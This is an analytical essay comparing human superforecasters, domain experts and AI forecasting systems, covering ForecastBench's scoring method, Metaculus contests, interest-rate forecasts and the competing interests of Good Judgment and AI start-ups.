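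The same caution helped the superforecasters with climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have assumed that technology usually improves slowly, which made them less wrong than the experts here but more wrong about AI. This helps explain how the two groups could do about equally well overall.

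In both groups, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts in the tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. Pooling mainly removes errors that differ from person to person, and the superforecasters' errors about AI were mostly in the same direction. This matters because Good Judgment sells pooled forecasts. The firm insists in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that superforecasting is a team process whose value comes from combining many trained people's forecasts.

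### The newest forecasts

FRI now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month, in a project that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The table compares the panel's latest AGI dates, from April and May 2026, with the firm's 2023 figures:

| | Good Judgment Inc, 2023 | FRI's panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI | AI that can do roughly any human job | AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
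| Cost limit | $25 an hour | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2100 | 60% | 80% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 40% | 2070 | About 2047 |

FRI's definition of AGI is less strict about physical work and cost, but it is harder to meet because the AI must outperform most professionals. Strictly speaking, the 80% is also the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Questions about what panelists will later conclude are easy to misreport, and FRI had to correct its first post about the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how it presented one.

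There is better evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds, because FRI asked the same people the same question twice. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster expects AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expects this in 2030.

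Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. When the survey opened, the best AI system could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. Superforecasters expected that length to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier survey, superforecasters had expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests this date was also too late.

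In the next survey, from May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a median 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the experts' median at 62% and the public's at 35%. The most commonly expected causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Such events are far smaller than the trillion-dollar failures in Carlsmith's argument and needn't involve an AI system seeking power, so superforecasters can consider serious harm from AI likely and still give a low estimate of existential risk.

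### Does accuracy on short questions carry over to long ones?

Forecasting skill plausibly carries over to questions about AI, because looking for base rates, revising when news arrives and pooling many people's judgments are useful whatever the subject or deadline. An AI takeover would also be partly a political and military struggle, about which a good geopolitical forecaster may know more than a computer scientist.

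Cleo Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that some people earned a great reputation for forecasting AI while the main question was how fast the technology would improve, but that politics, economics and culture will now matter more. Those people have a worse record on such subjects. Superforecasters have been strong on politics and economics and weak on AI progress, so Nardo's argument favors them.

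FRI compared people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. This counts against citing the superforecasters' short-run record as proof that their 0.38% is right, but it doesn't support the experts' 3% either. The test is fairly weak, because luck has a large effect on one person's score over 38 questions and could hide a modest link between accuracy and risk estimates.

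The errors about AI progress are more informative, but they bear more on when AGI will arrive than on how dangerous it would be. In the tournament, FRI also asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% (the first figure comes from a separate survey, which is why it isn't 0.38%). So even if they had been persuaded that AI would advance much faster, their estimate would still have been a third of the experts'. The rest of the gap depends on how advanced AI would behave and how well people would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

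More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. In one, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave a 9% chance.

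## What do the firm's leaders say about AI?

Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, argues that nobody has yet shown that AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters. Philip Tetlock, the firm's best-known founder, thinks AI may soon match or pass the best human forecasters. They have said much less about whether AI is dangerous. Hatch has published no estimate of that risk, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers don't appear to have published one either.

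### AI as a danger

The risk figures that people associate with the firm's leaders came from forecasters they recruited. The 1% from the Open Philanthropy project is the median of superforecasters' answers, not Hatch's opinion. Tetlock co-authored the study behind *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* with six others, but its 0.12% and 20% are the medians of the two groups who took part, not his own estimates. The study examined why informed people disagree so much about AI, which did not require its authors to take a side.

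### Hatch's case for human forecasters

In 2025 Hatch told The Guardian that he expected AI to excel at questions such as monthly inflation, while people would still do better where data are sparse and judgment matters more. He thought the best forecasts would come from people and AI together. Tetlock's co-author Gardner quotes the remark in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* and adds that he and Tetlock ended their 2015 book, *Superforecasting*, with much the same expectation. Mellers took a similar view in her 2023 paper on human and algorithmic predictions, doubting that people would or should soon hand geopolitical forecasting over to algorithms.

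Hatch told The New York Times in early 2026 that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Superforecasters also start from what happened in similar past cases, so his argument depends on people being better than machines at noticing when the past has stopped being a good guide.

The argument became more urgent for the firm in July 2026, when *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a widely read post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that the best AI and human forecasters were too close to tell apart. Days later FRI announced similar results from ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI forecasting. The firm replied with the unsigned *Not So Fast* and then with a post under Hatch's name. Both argue mainly that ForecastBench can't support the claims people base on it.

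### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered newer questions since then.

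FRI therefore has to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published code and data, explains how this works for market questions. FRI takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative score means they beat the market.

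To get a figure that is easier to read, FRI adds back the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, $C$, and converts the result to an index. With adjusted score $a$,

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + a}\right)$$

In August 2026 $C$ was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had an adjusted score of −0.0220 and an index of 76.6.

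Comparing the index across dates can be misleading. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Their index then fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because newer questions had raised $C$ by 37%. Comparing two forecasters on the same day is more informative, and by that measure Cassi moved ahead on 29 June.

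### The finding of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025. By 16 July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish superforecasters from several AI systems, including ones from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, the strongest of the group, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and chooses a probability.

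The test of Cassi's overall score gave p = 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Such results don't prove equality. If one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 60%, tossing each 20 times will usually show no significant difference, because 20 tosses are too few to detect the gap. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a researcher has to decide how small a gap would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. FRI was fairly careful about this. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warned that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

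In results from FRI's panel published in February 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. FRI called the superforecasters, whose median was 2028, the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* fairly objected to the word "bullish", because many of those who gave early dates had explained that the test favoured AI. They weren't necessarily expecting AI to become the better forecaster in general.

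### Do the firm's objections hold?

Hatch is right to complain that newer models and the superforecasters answered different questions. Good Judgment quotes FRI's confirmation that they have no questions in common. The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the questions differ, since people who forecast well in 2024 haven't become worse at it. It would also matter if superforecasters have improved since then, perhaps by using AI themselves.

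It is harder to judge how much the different questions distort the result. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual share of questions on which the market was unsure, and found that correcting for this only moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, the comparison would favour the humans, because today's AI systems are measured against a harder benchmark than the superforecasters were.

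The firm's best objection is probably that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams argue and revise. FRI did pool the individual forecasts, but taking a median doesn't let forecasters learn what others have noticed. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary teams beat the plain wisdom of the crowd by about 10%. If discussion reduced the superforecasters' error on market questions by the same proportion, their Brier score would fall from 0.083 to about 0.075, and their adjusted score would be about −0.026, which is better than Cassi's. The 10% comes from a different group of people and may not apply here, but Cassi's lead is small enough that teamwork could reverse it.

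Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the firm points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus found that this is a serious problem for most entries. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. FRI's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged.

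But copying market prices can't explain Cassi's score. A system that submitted the live price on the due date would have scored only 72.3, below both Cassi and the superforecasters. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some cited them in their written reasons.

Luck better explains at least part of Cassi's lead. With hundreds of entries, a few will do well by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no forecaster, human or AI, that had demonstrably beaten the price. Dominus still takes Cassi's result seriously because FRI had singled Cassi out before the analysis, but that defence is rather weak, since FRI did so because Cassi led the same table.

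The firm's last objection is that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions, while its clients bring it messier problems. Dominus's figures give this some support. On about half of the market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little for judgment to add.

Hatch expects people to do better than AI on geopolitics, policy, emerging technology and strategic risk. He also writes that nobody has compared the two head to head on such questions, so anyone who declares a winner is guessing. His own expectation is untested too. The firm says large language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that the sample is small.

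The view that humans have an advantage on unusual questions has some independent support. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions, but reports that FRI researchers still think it is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. He also finds that both superforecasters and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, predict that AI won't forecast geopolitics much better than trained people because most of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, AI could still catch up with trained people.

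However, some questions seem short of data only because people lack the time to find it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a forecasting system from the start-up Preseen that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

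### Interest rates

The firm's favourite evidence comes from the Financial Times, which has tracked forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports the newspaper's finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024–25. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes another article from the series, which reported that superforecasters had also beaten the market in 2023.

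In July 2026 the newspaper added an AI system to the comparison. It tested the system on past decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop it from using information published after each one. The AI did about as well as the market. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports the same result. According to Good Judgment, the AI's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices, so its forecasts tended to move with the market.

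The firm's main example is the rate cut of September 2025. Superforecasters stayed at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. All three forecasts were right, and their scores differ very little. A forecast of 100% scored 0, 92% would have scored 0.006, and 88% would have scored 0.014. Forecasting 100% was also a gamble, because it scores better on average than 92% only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%.

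The longer record is more persuasive than this one decision. But the Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the comparison with AI covers fewer than 15. It is also weak evidence about forecasting with sparse data, since interest-rate forecasters can use abundant statistics and prices from a liquid market. If superforecasters are better here, they are beating AI on the sort of subject where Hatch expects it to be strong. Other evidence from finance favours AI. A Preseen system beat every human in a finance-only tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten.

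### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus also compares AI systems ("bots") with its professional forecasters ("Pros") on the same questions. In July, Good Judgment noted that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". Newer results have made that description outdated. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won.

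| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 had a p-value of 0.935, so a gap of that size would be unsurprising even if the two teams were equally good, though this doesn't show that they are. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval for the spring score of −4.87 to 2.37. The results therefore fit anything from a Pro lead of nearly five points to a bot lead of more than two, but not a lead of 20 points, so the bots have caught up a great deal since 2025.

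The best human forecasters may still be ahead of the bots. Wilson found that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, although Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Hatch says that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters in the firm's trademarked sense. That is a good reason not to judge his own forecasters by these results, but it also means that the Pros' earlier victories were never strong evidence of superforecasters' skill.

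Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament in which people and bots compete together. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. De Neufville reported that in late August, with the contest still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. Each Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. The bots near the top are specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a general-purpose Claude model with a news search tool came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but only 33rd of the 54 who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions.

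### The contest Hatch wants

Hatch has invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and any other leading AI lab to compete with superforecasters. Both sides would get the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules. When he wrote, no lab had accepted. The firm would also like real decision-makers to suggest the questions and would let forecasters update their answers in public.

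This would test the firm's claims much better than ForecastBench does now. But start-ups such as Cassi and Preseen build many of the strongest forecasting systems, so a contest with only the big labs could leave out the toughest opponents.

FRI has promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. Harford wrote that FRI was still gathering human forecasts, and it doesn't appear to have published results by early December. New forecasts would update the old baseline, but they wouldn't satisfy Good Judgment if the superforecasters again worked alone. The firm has already warned that a similar exercise would "merely reset the clock".

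### Tetlock's view and the commercial interests

Tetlock sounds more willing than Hatch to concede that AI may match human forecasters. In June 2026 he told a conference that it was strange to spend so much time improving human judgment when AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans", according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future?* quotes him calling AI forecasting a "paradigm shift", after research in which the combined forecasts of several language models were about as accurate as people's. Their views don't flatly contradict each other, because Tetlock is talking about what may happen soon and Hatch about what anyone has shown so far.

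Their positions also give them different incentives. Hatch runs a company that sells human forecasts, and AI doesn't have to be more accurate than people to threaten that business. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that the start-up FutureSearch's system produced in five minutes, and estimated that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Tetlock co-founded the firm, but he is also president of FRI and advises ForecastBench. His remark goes against the firm's interest, which makes it somewhat more credible, but the remark also makes FRI's research look more important.

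The start-ups have as much reason to exaggerate as the firm has to be sceptical. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Even if that's true, the AI may not judge each question better than a top human, because a bot can profit by searching hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets. Another start-up, Lightning Rod, published its account of the ForecastBench results, *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, on the blog it uses to promote its own model.

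Good Judgment already uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to drafting reports, and Hatch says it is building its own AI tools for forecasting and writing questions. The firm says it always keeps people involved in client work.
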